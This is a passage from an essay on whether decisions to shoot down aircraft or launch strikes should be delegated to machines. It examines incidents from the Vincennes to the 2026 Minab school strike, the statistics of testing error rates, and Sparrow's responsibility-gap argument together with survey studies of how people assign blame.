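A weapon that sometimes fires on a harmless plane could still be an improvement if ministers and officers would do so more often. This is probably the best argument for delegation, and it does not require machines to have moral judgement or proper motives:

1. Machines would kill fewer innocent people in these decisions than human decision-makers do.
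2. When several means would achieve the same legitimate aim, one should use the means that kills the fewest innocent people.
3. So people should delegate these decisions to machines.

The first premise has to cover both kinds of error, because a machine that never fired would avoid shooting down harmless airliners but let every real attack through.

### Fear, fatigue and the safer means

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, defends the first premise in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). A soldier who waits to be sure of a target may die, so soldiers often shoot early. A robot can take that risk. It also doesn't get tired, frightened or angry, and it has no friends to avenge. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property, and those with high levels of anger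 were more likely to have done so. He expects robots to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) likewise points to fear and time pressure as influences on human decisions in war.

Defenders can support the second premise with Bradley Strawser's *Moral Predators* (2010), which argues that commanders must not expose their own people to lethal risk without good reason. If a remotely piloted drone can do a job as well as a crewed aircraft, they must therefore use the drone. Strawser was defending drones with human pilots, and he later co-wrote the argument that machines cannot act for the right reasons. But his principle is easy to extend to people who never volunteered for danger. If it is wrong to expose a fighter pilot to needless risk, it must be at least as wrong to expose passengers or a child.

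Strawser's duty holds only if other things are equal, so someone who thinks killing by machine is wrong in itself can accept the duty and still reject the conclusion. For everyone else, the argument depends mainly on its first premise, which is a factual claim.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air 655, an Airbus on a routine flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar tracking with missile control, showed the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civil code, but the crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire three minutes and 40 seconds after first seeing the plane as a possible threat, and all 290 people aboard died.

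Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, compared the crew's statements with the ship's data tapes and found that Aegis had worked as designed. One operator had left his equipment trained on the airport, where it probably picked up the code of a military aircraft. Someone checked the timetable of civil flights and missed this one, which had left 27 minutes late. Crew members reported that the plane was descending when the recorded data showed it climbing. Fogarty thought that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role, since the crew already expected an attack.

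Arkin cites this incident, which supports his argument well. A program that read the altitude directly from the radar would have detected that the plane was climbing. The displays had also made the crew's mistake more likely, because they showed altitude as a number, and an operator had to compare successive readings to see whether it was rising or falling.

A badly chosen rule could have led to the same mistake, though. The plane came from an airfield that fighters used, flew towards the ship and did not respond to repeated warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency that it could not receive. A system programmed to fire on those three signs would have fired. The plane's civil transponder code could not settle the matter, because a fighter can transmit one too.

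### The Patriots in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, and in both cases the first error was in the software. On 23 March, the Patriot system classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed it was attacking them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

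The British defence ministry's inquiry found several causes. The designers had based the system's profile of an anti-radiation missile on the many types in use around the world, not on the threat from Iraq, so it was broad enough to fit a descending jet. The device that identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The battery's main communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not see the wider picture. Their training had taught them to react fast and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

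On 2 April another Patriot unit killed an American pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system mistook his F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. The crew had very little time, because a ballistic missile arrives within minutes. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready without intending to fire yet, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired.

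In 2005, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It blamed poor identification of friendly aircraft, a poor overall picture of the airspace, and largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks. The actual attacks were light. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

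Those figures give two very different error rates. Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft over 41,000 sorties, or about one in every 20,000, although many of those flights never came near a battery. The batteries also engaged nine missiles, so two of their 11 targets, about 18 per cent, were friendly. When real threats are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce a large share of wrong targets, so a buyer of such a system should ask for both rates.

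### The Ukrainian airliner over Tehran

Ukraine International Airlines 752 took off from Tehran on 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at American troops in Iraq. Iran's air defence forces expected retaliation, but the authorities had left the airspace open to civil flights. A Revolutionary Guard unit with a Tor short-range missile system shot the plane down, and all 176 people aboard died.

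Iran's accident investigators reported in 2021 that the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it, so its bearings were off by 107 degrees. The system showed an object approaching from the south-west when the plane was flying away from the airport. The operator took it for an incoming cruise missile, could not get a message through to the command centre and fired without permission, less than a minute after detecting it. A Canadian forensic team, which lacked access to most of the evidence, found no sign that anyone had planned the attack. It held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible for the conditions that made the attack possible.

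Arkin's argument has less force here. The operator was probably frightened, but a program without fear, using the same misaligned launcher, would also have detected an object approaching Tehran. The operator's orders required contact with the command centre before firing, and a program given the same rule would at least have followed it and held fire. Yet a state that expects an attack on its communications may not want a weapon that cannot fire without them.

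### Two shootdowns in one week

Such mistakes still happen with newer equipment. On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg*, a sister ship of the *Vincennes* with a later version of Aegis, shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group in the Red Sea after hours of Houthi drone and missile attacks. The crew mistook the returning jet for an anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, published in December 2025, faulted the captain's decision to fire, given all the information available aboard, and criticised poor coordination and training. The crew had only moments to decide, but other people in the carrier group knew where the jet was.

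Three days later, an Azerbaijan Airlines plane was approaching Grozny in Russia while Ukrainian drones were attacking the area. It was badly damaged over the city, flew on across the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. President Vladimir Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that two Russian air defence missiles had exploded about ten metres from the plane. He said they had been fired at drones, and he also mentioned technical failures. It is not publicly known what the missile crew saw on their screens, what they believed or how long they had, so nobody outside Russia can say how much of the error was theirs. The case is a warning for any state that automates its defence against drones near airports, because missiles meant for unmanned targets can still endanger airline passengers.

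These incidents show how people and machines go wrong but not how often, because investigators write long reports when a crew shoots down the wrong plane and usually none when a crew correctly ignores an alarm. One exception is from September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve more than five missiles. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellite's alarm. Petrov later said he was only about half sure. One lucky judgement doesn't show that human officers are reliable, but a comparison that leaves out such cases will make machines look better than they are.

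### A mistaken strike in Kabul

Humans also have a poor record in the strike case. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, American officers watched a white car for about eight hours and concluded that the driver was preparing another attack. They saw him load containers that they thought held explosives but that probably held water. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker. The officers' missile strike killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children. The US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. He also found that the video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, though the child was easy to miss.

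The officers failed to see the child and misjudged what a man was carrying. Software that detects people in video might well have spotted the child, and a rule allowing no civilian deaths would then have stopped the strike. But the software could not have told from the same video whether the man was carrying water or explosives.

### What is known about Gaza

The Israeli military has publicly acknowledged using Habsora to produce targets quickly in Gaza, but far more claims about its systems come from journalism. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham, writing for +972 Magazine and Local Call, quoted six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers on a system called Lavender. They said that it rated people by how likely they were to be militants and had marked as many as 37,000. They also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army had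 reportedly checked a sample and found that about 10 per cent of the people marked were not militants or had only loose connections to armed groups.

The military denied using an AI system to identify or predict who was a terrorist. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. No public investigation has settled the disagreement.

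If the officers' figures are right, the list included about 3,700 people who should not have been on it. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of mistaken deaths. The figure also does not refute the first premise, because nobody has published the error rate of human analysts who drew up such lists by hand. The officers also said that in the first weeks they could kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, a limit that human commanders had set. In December 2024 The New York Times reported an Israeli order that allowed officers to endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike. A more accurate Lavender would have marked fewer people wrongly, but it would not have protected the families of correctly identified militants.

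### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States used AI on a larger scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Maven, which started as software for analysing drone video, had by then become a planning system built by Palantir. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) describes how Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The American version ran partly on Anthropic's Claude. Senior officials said Maven also helped choose weapons (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

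On the first morning of the Iran war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, and ranks the strike among the deadliest American attacks on civilians since the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

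The Pentagon had still not published its investigation into the school strike by 26 November. In May, Cooper told Congress that the inquiry was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) note in *US probe into strike on Iran girls' school near conclusion* that archived pages of the school's website place it next to a Revolutionary Guard compound. In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the missile had hit the building it was aimed at and that the damage did not come from an attack on the compound next door. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The finding is not legally binding, and the White House rejected it.

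Press reports, mostly based on unnamed officials, explain more:

- The school had once been part of the military compound, but satellite images show that it had its own walls and entrances by 2016 and a play area by 2017, according to the Washington Post. One person told the newspaper that the target list described the building as a factory.
- American planners calculated the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, sources said in CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.
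- An analyst had questioned the entry as early as 2019. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) cites public reporting of this in a letter asking the defence secretary why nobody had acted on it.
- The targeting platform contained warnings that its information was out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". A separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes at the site, and its findings never reached the database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting.

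Maven's part in the strike is unclear. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the site had probably been on a target list for years before the war. Officials quoted by The New York Times (2026) thought a familiar kind of human error was more likely than a failure of new technology, and said that Claude does not directly create targets.

If these reports are accurate, one program detected that the site had changed, another flagged the data as old, and people ignored the warning. Defenders of delegation can fairly say that a program barred from striking on old information would have spared the school, but the commanders who bypassed the warnings to have enough targets on the first day could have switched off that rule for the same reason. A machine that chose its own targets from the database without such a rule would also have attacked the school. The missile was accurate,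 so better guidance would not have helped. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told the Washington Post that the biggest challenge was giving such systems current and accurate data.

### More accurate strikes, and more of them

A machine that makes mistakes at a lower rate than human planners can still make more of them in total if it finds targets faster. The argument from lives saved usually leaves this out, because it compares one human decision with one machine decision. Suppose human planners find 4,000 targets and 2 per cent of their strikes mistakenly hit civilians, which makes 80 mistakes. A machine with half that error rate that finds 13,500 targets would make 135 mistakes. *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services* (Cooper, 2026) gives a similar number of American strikes, more than 13,500, for the first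 38 days of the war. The error rates are invented, since nobody has published real ones.

A faster campaign may sometimes save lives overall by ending the war sooner, but the war with Iran was still going on nine months later. Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

Finding the real error rate also requires someone to look for errors. In May, Cooper told the Senate that he knew of only one incident of civilian casualties in more than 13,600 strikes, the one at the school (Miami Herald, 2026). The UN mission attributed a second strike to the United States, one that killed 22 civilians in the town of Lamerd, but the American military denies responsibility. Even for Minab, the military had not begun its usual in-depth intelligence review by early July, CNN's Zachary Cohen reported in *US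 military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. An official told Cohen that the independent investigation had replaced that review.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the decision afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine makes it. This seems a little too strong, because some checks come too late for the victims. But Lewis is right that the first premise can't be tested without checks, because an air force that doesn't investigate its mistakes can't know whether machines have reduced them.

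### Three hundred thousand trials

Even a conscientious air force would struggle to measure a machine's error rate for hijacked airliners. Under the statistical rule of three, if a machine makes no errors in *m* independent trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/*m*.

The rule follows from the probability that a machine with error rate *e* completes *m* trials without an error, which is (1 − *e*)^*m*. For small *e*, this probability falls to 5 per cent when *m* is about 3/*e*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A machine with a higher error rate would probably have failed at least once by then. To show that *e* is below 1 in 100,000, testers therefore need about 300,000 trials without an error. If one error occurs, they need about 474,000 trials in total.

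German fighters take off at most about 24 times a year to check on silent planes. At that rate, 300,000 trials would take 12,500 years. Twenty countries with as many alerts each could pool their data and finish in 625 years. Accepting a maximum error rate of 1 in 1,000 would reduce the requirement to 3,000 trials, or 125 years of German alerts, but a machine with that error rate would shoot down a harmless plane about every 42 years at the German rate of alerts.

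Testers could get more data by connecting a machine to live radar without letting it fire, and recording each time it would have done so. German air traffic control handles roughly three million flights a year, so 300,000 trials would take about five weeks. If the machine made no mistakes in those trials, the rule of three would put its error rate below about 1 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. But the rule works only if the trials resemble the situations in which people will rely on the machine. Most of these trials would be easy, since nearly all planes answer the radio and stay on course, and the dangerous mistakes will probably involve silent planes. An error rate of 1 in 100,000 is also far too high for a machine that judges every flight, because it would shoot down about 30 harmless planes a year.

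Missed attacks are even harder to measure, because testing for them requires real attacks. Even a machine that would have recognised all four planes hijacked on 11 September 2001 could miss up to 53 per cent of such attacks, at the same level of confidence. Cooper counts more than 6,000 attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles intercepted by the United States and its partners in the war with Iran. These interceptions are good evidence that air defences can hit such weapons, but little evidence of how well a machine would recognise a hijacked airliner, because none of the weapons carried passengers.

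The count also must restart whenever engineers change the software in a way that might affect its decisions. A machine that learns continually might never stay the same long enough to finish the test.

None of this shows that the minister would do better, because nobody can measure the minister's error rate either, and the minister has probably never faced a real case. Without both error rates, the first premise is still a guess when applied to hijacked airliners, even if it is true of missiles.

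### What simulation adds

A computer can simulate 300,000 hijackings overnight. Simulations can combine faults that rarely occur together, such as a broken radio, a wrong transponder code and a storm that forces a plane off course. They can also test human crews and machines on identical cases, which is not possible with records of real incidents. If a machine does worse than the crews in simulation, there is little reason to trust it to decide whether to fire a missile.

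A good result is harder to interpret, because the simulated planes behave as the designers expect. Suppose that the simulator covers 99.9 per cent of the situations a machine will meet, and the machine makes one error in 100,000 of them. In the remaining 0.1 per cent, which nobody thought of, it is wrong one time in ten. Its overall error rate is then

0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00011,

or about 1 in 9,000. That is 11 times as high as the tests suggest, and almost all of it comes from the cases that nobody simulated. More simulations of the familiar cases would not reveal this. The shootdown of the Tornado required a broad missile profile, a friendly aircraft that could not identify itself and a battery without its communications equipment, all at once. Testers could simulate that combination easily now that they know about it.

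### An enemy who knows the rule

Hijackers, unlike radio faults or storms, might study an automated system to find ways around it. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to get past a sensor designed to detect people. To train the sensor, engineers had spent days recording the Marines walking around. It detected none of the eight, including two who somersaulted towards it for 300 metres, two who hid under a cardboard box, and one who dressed up as a fir tree.

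Hijackers who know the rule for airliners can avoid triggering it. If the weapon fires only on planes that have been silent for some time and have left their flight plans, they can keep the transponder on, make the pilot answer the radio and follow the approach to a city airport until they are close to the target. At 400 kilometres an hour, a plane covers the last ten kilometres in 90 seconds. If the rule uses a *k* of 5 and assumes that 1,000 people will die at the target, the machine will not fire on a flight with more than 200 passengers, so hijackers can choose one.

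In the strike case, terrorists who know that the machine never fires when it detects a child have a reason to keep a child nearby. Commanders can remove that incentive by allowing one or two civilian deaths, but then the machine will kill children whom nobody put there on purpose.

An enemy could also try to trigger the rule against a harmless plane, without hijacking it, so that the state kills its own passengers. In September 2023 OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and other aviation staff, reported that false satellite signals were leading planes off course near Iran, and that one business jet had almost entered Iranian airspace without clearance. An attacker who could also jam a plane's radio would reproduce two of the usual warning signs, a change of course and radio silence.

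Keeping the rule secret makes all this harder, but it also prevents public scrutiny. An enemy may still learn part of the rule by sending planes or drones towards a site and watching the response. The air force could make the machine somewhat unpredictable, but then passengers on two identical flights might live or die by chance. If every battery uses the same software, a trick that works against one will work against all of them until someone updates the software.

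People also follow predictable rules, as the air defence staff did on 11 September 2001, but they can adapt quickly to new information. The passengers of United 93 learned by telephone what had happened to the other planes and began to fight back about half an hour after the hijacking started. A fixed rule cannot change that quickly, and a language model that received such news as input would also receive whatever the hijackers sent.

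## Who is to blame when a machine decides

Even a thoroughly tested automated weapon will sometimes kill people it should have spared, and their families will want to know who is responsible. If a minister orders the air force to shoot down a harmless airliner, the minister can be questioned, dismissed or put on trial. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that if a machine makes the decision, there may be nobody to hold responsible, and that this is reason enough not to use such machines in war.

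### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an armed aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It has not malfunctioned or misread the scene. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try instead. His argument is roughly this:

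1. It is permissible to use a weapon in war only if it is normally possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what the machine chooses, because they could neither predict nor control it.
3. The commander who sent it is not responsible either, because the orders did not determine what it chose.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
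5. So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

A responsibility gap is a wrongful death for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. The term goes back to a 2004 essay by Andreas Matthias about machines that learn.

Sparrow defends the first premise mainly by appealing to respect. He thinks that an army which kills enemies without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. A practical reason is that courts cannot prosecute war crimes without defendants. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is at fault, but he objects to weapons that routinely cause such deaths. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with landmines.

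The other premises apply only to machines that are fairly independent. Sparrow compares the autonomous weapons of 2007 to long-range artillery, whose users know that some shells will land off target and are responsible when they do. He thinks the gap appears once a machine learns from experience and chooses targets for reasons of its own. It is then like a child soldier, who is too independent for adults to control fully but not mature enough to bear the blame. The argument therefore applies mainly to weapons that make their own judgments, and hardly at all to those that follow a fixed rule.

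This objection also has some force against a machine that only advises. Sparrow describes software that uses icons to show a fighter pilot whether each nearby aircraft is friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is still responsible if an icon is wrong. A minister who has to rely on the label "suspected renegade" is in much the same position.

### The programmers, the commander and the machine

Sparrow excuses the programmers for two reasons. First, if they have warned that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, whoever uses it anyway takes on the responsibility. Second, if the machine learns, blaming them for its choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The first reason is sound, but it only moves the responsibility to the user. The second is weaker because programmers, unlike parents, design the machine for one job and test it on simulated hijackings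 before giving it control of a missile battery.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the comparison with child soldiers to argue against Sparrow. They agree that responsibility gaps exist. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed a British toddler, James Bulger, and if their parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible. But when child soldiers of the Lord's Resistance Army killed people in and around northern Uganda, its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him arm the children were responsible. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone not competent to do it, and negligent people are responsible for the result.

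This defeats the third premise in most realistic cases. Commanders can be responsible for a death that they did not intend or foresee in detail if they knowingly took the risk. However, the reply changes what they are responsible for. Suppose tests had shown that the aircraft would attack surrendering soldiers once in a million missions, and the commander had a good reason to send it. The commander took a risk, perhaps a reasonable one, but nobody committed a war crime, although a human pilot who dropped the same bombs would have.

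Whether it matters that nobody is to blame depends on what one thinks the machine has done. If the machine is not a moral agent, its choice is no more a crime than a brake failure is, and there need not be a culprit. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument on the grounds that it presupposes something incoherent. It is certainly odd to say that a machine's decisions are real enough to relieve everyone else of blame but not real enough for the machine to bear any. Sparrow could rightly answer that ten-year-olds' decisions are like this, but ten-year-olds have minds and wishes of their own, and he would need to show that a weapon does too.

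Several people can also share the responsibility. Simpson and Müller expect that it will usually extend to senior officers and politicians. Sharing responsibility doesn't make each person less responsible, just as a getaway driver is no less guilty because two other people robbed the bank. But it is often harder to find out who knew what. If press reports about the school in Minab are accurate, several people may be responsible, but the families still have no official account of who they are.

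Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone agree in advance to accept responsibility for what the machine does, in exchange for a prestigious office, even without any other causal link to the machine's actions. This satisfies the letter of Sparrow's condition that someone "should accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible". It also weakens his complaint that blaming the commander would be unfair, provided that the commander could have refused the job. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone guilty, just as offering to serve a thief's sentence does not make an innocent man a thief. The arrangement can determine only who resigns, apologises and pays compensation.

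The fourth premise is the hardest to dispute. Sparrow imagines docking a machine's wages, restraining it, giving it electric shocks or destroying it, and argues that none of this would punish the machine unless it suffered. Its suffering would have to be real enough that people would feel they owed it something if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, so an army would gain nothing morally by sending it to die in a soldier's place.

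That leaves the first premise. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* argues that leaders must remain accountable for using force, but that refusing to use AI may also be a failing if AI could reasonably reduce harm to civilians. Suppose soldiers would kill 20 civilians in a campaign, with someone to blame for each death, while machines would kill ten, with nobody to blame. Choosing the soldiers would mean ten more deaths, which would hardly show respect for the people killed. Sparrow's principle, like the argument that machines cannot act for the right reasons, is a good reason to prefer human decisions when the death tolls are similar, but it is too strong as an absolute condition.

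Sparrow has since become more cautious. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he provisionally concludes that none of the criticisms he reviews rules out using autonomous weapons in limited roles against particular kinds of target. He then looks for a different objection in the idea of respect that underlies the ethics of war.

### Risks that engineers may take

Simpson and Müller think the debate should be about risk. Engineers build a bridge for certain conditions, such as temperatures between −20 and 50 degrees and vehicles of up to five tons. If someone drives a seven-ton lorry over it and it collapses, the driver is to blame. If it collapses under a lighter lorry because there was too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses after the kind of heavy rain that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money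 for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller use the term "tolerance level" for the reliability that a system must achieve.

With some products, a single failure does not show whether they meet the standard. If the standard allows a malaria drug to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000, only the records of many patients can show whether the drug meets it. A company whose drug meets the standard is not to blame when one patient hallucinates, but it is still responsible for selling something it knew to be risky, and it may owe the patient compensation.

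A weapon could leave the same kind of gap. If the standard allowed one civilian death for every 100 enemy fighters, and everyone had done their job, nobody would be to blame for that death. If someone had not, the blame would fall on regulators who failed to set a proper standard, engineers who failed to meet it, or commanders who used the weapon outside its limits. Simpson and Müller require that the weapon put civilians at less risk than a wholly human force would, and that the risk be as low as technology can make it.

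A lower total number of deaths is not enough for them. They discuss an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a small risk of death, and add a policy of their own, G:

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
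| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it benefits the rest by making a million people five times as likely to die. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller argue that a good enough autonomous weapon would be like G, because it would remove the risk to the soldiers it replaces and reduce the risk to civilians on the other side.

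A weapon that kills a civilian has done what its builders wanted, but to the wrong person, whereas a bridge that kills people has failed to do what its builders wanted. It would therefore be reasonable to demand a larger safety margin for weapons than for bridges, but this difference does not show that no safety standard for weapons could be acceptable.

### A rule approved eight years ago

Suppose parliament approved a rule eight years ago for a missile battery near the capital. Under the rule, the battery fires at silent aircraft that leave their flight plans, ignore warning shots and come too close to a listed site. One night an airliner with a dead radio turns to avoid a storm. Its crew do not see the warning shots, and the battery shoots it down, killing all 150 people aboard. The software has done what the rule required. The minister who proposed the rule has died, the engineers have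 moved to other companies, and the officer on duty only switched the battery on.

Sparrow's argument does not cover this case, because the machine did not choose anything. The people who approved the rule accepted a risk, and they could have calculated it. Suppose the battery wrongly fires at one in 1,000 harmless silent planes and deals with 24 of them a year. The probability that it shoots down at least one in ten years is

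1 − 0.999^240 ≈ 0.21,

and the expected number of deaths among passengers is 0.24 × 150 = 36. Members of parliament who saw these figures accepted the deaths, although they did not know whose they would be. If they never asked for the figures, they were negligent.

The eight years matter less than one might expect, because the rule was in force that night only because each government had kept it. If air traffic had grown or radios had become less reliable, the current minister ought to have reviewed the rule and is responsible for not doing so. The duty officer probably has an excuse if she used the battery within its limits and had no reason to doubt it.

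The people responsible are also to blame if they were not entitled to impose the risk. In a country like Germany, where nobody may shoot down an airliner with innocent people aboard, passengers face almost no risk from their own air force. Installing the battery would increase that risk. Unless it deterred hijackers, it would make only people on the ground safer, because passengers would die when it fired. This is like policy F, with airline crews among the unlucky million. Someone who flies twice a year and works in a tower might still gain overall, much like the islanders who agreed on where to send the rescue ship, but a flight attendant who lives in a village would not. By Simpson and Müller's test, whoever installed the battery would therefore be to blame for the 150 deaths.

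In a country where a minister may already order a plane shot down, the battery might pass the test if it shot down fewer harmless planes than the minister would. Nobody has measured either error rate, so a government that installed the battery would be guessing whether it passed.

If the battery had used its own judgement, the people who approved it would have known less about what it would do. This would not excuse them, because they did not have to install it. But Sparrow is right that it would be unfair to punish an officer for the battery's choices if her superiors had ordered her to use it.

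### How people judge the strike case

People may not assign blame the way philosophers recommend, and psychologists have used the strike case to find out. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) reports three surveys about a missile strike on a terrorist compound. The decision fell to a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an artificial intelligence. Launching the missile would risk a child's life, while cancelling the strike would risk a terrorist attack. Participants judged what the pilot or machine should do and how much blame it deserved for what it then did.

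Many participants were reluctant to judge a machine in moral terms. Only 72 per cent were comfortable doing so for the AI and 51 per cent for the drone, and Malle and colleagues excluded those who were not. Of the remaining participants, more than 80 per cent thought the missile should be launched, whether a human or a machine was deciding. But they blamed the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, and did not show this pattern when blaming the machines.

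Malle and colleagues think this is because people see the pilot as part of a chain of command. A pilot who launches the missile is doing what superiors want, which provides some justification, while one who cancels is going against them. People are less ready to see a machine as part of such a structure, so its decisions do not gain or lose justification in the same way. Malle and colleagues still favoured this explanation after testing it in the third study, though they wrote only that the differences "seem to stem" from such assumptions. The abstract of the 2019 book chapter on this work gave the same findings and explanation.

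The exclusions make the comparison harder to interpret. The judgements of the drone come only from the half of readers who were willing to judge one, while nobody could refuse to judge the pilot on the ground that he was not a moral agent. The two groups of readers may therefore have differed in more than whether they judged a drone or a pilot.

How people assign blame depends a lot on the scenario, as a similar dilemma about a runaway mine train shows. In a 2015 experiment by Malle and others, diverting the train would save four miners and kill one. On a scale from 0 to 100, blame for a human repairman averaged 60 if he diverted the train and 12 if he did nothing. For a robot, the averages were 40 and 29. People blamed the repairman more for acting, whereas they blamed the drone pilot more for not acting. The chain of command could explain this difference, because the repairman had no superiors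 waiting for him to act.

Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, repeated the mine experiment with 199 people, but changed the story so that the single miner's body would slow the train, making his death clearly a means of saving the others. The difference in blame between human and robot disappeared. Blame averaged 41.6 for diverting the train and 21.5 for doing nothing, whether a human or a robot was at the switch. Scheutz and Malle warn that the wording of the 2015 story was ambiguous and that the new story also placed more emphasis on saving lives, so the doctrine of double effect may not explain the different result.

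In a later chapter with the same title, Malle and Scheutz (2021) offer a different explanation for the findings. They now think people accept a human's justification because they can imagine having to make the decision themselves, but can't imagine what making it is like for a machine. They recommend that machines explain their decisions. That might make people more willing to accept a strike, but an explanation can also hide a bad decision, and a language model can write a persuasive explanation for either choice.

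### Robots, generals and programmers

Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, analysed how 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany responded to a version of Sparrow's example. A general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but its pilot, either a human or an AI, bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. Participants rated responsibility from 1 to 7.

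People thought the bombing equally wrong in both versions. They held the human pilot more responsible than the AI, but the AI's average rating was still above the middle of the scale, and it was close to the middle only in Japan. Sparrow had written that "we typically baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible machine. These participants mostly did not baulk, but about half of the people who read about the drone in Malle and colleagues' surveys did, so whether people baulk probably depends on the machine and on how researchers ask.

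People blamed the general more for sending an AI than for sending a human, and the average blame for pilot and general together was about the same in both versions. They seem to have shifted some of the blame from the pilot to the person who chose to use the machine, much as Simpson and Müller would recommend. Kneer and Christen say in their summary that people partly excuse humans who work with autonomous systems, but their figures for the general show the opposite. However, a general who sent an AI did get less blame than a human pilot who dropped the bombs.

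None of these participants judged the people who had programmed the machine. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 American adults about the mine train and varied who was responsible for the switch:

| Whom participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
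| A robot that the company's engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

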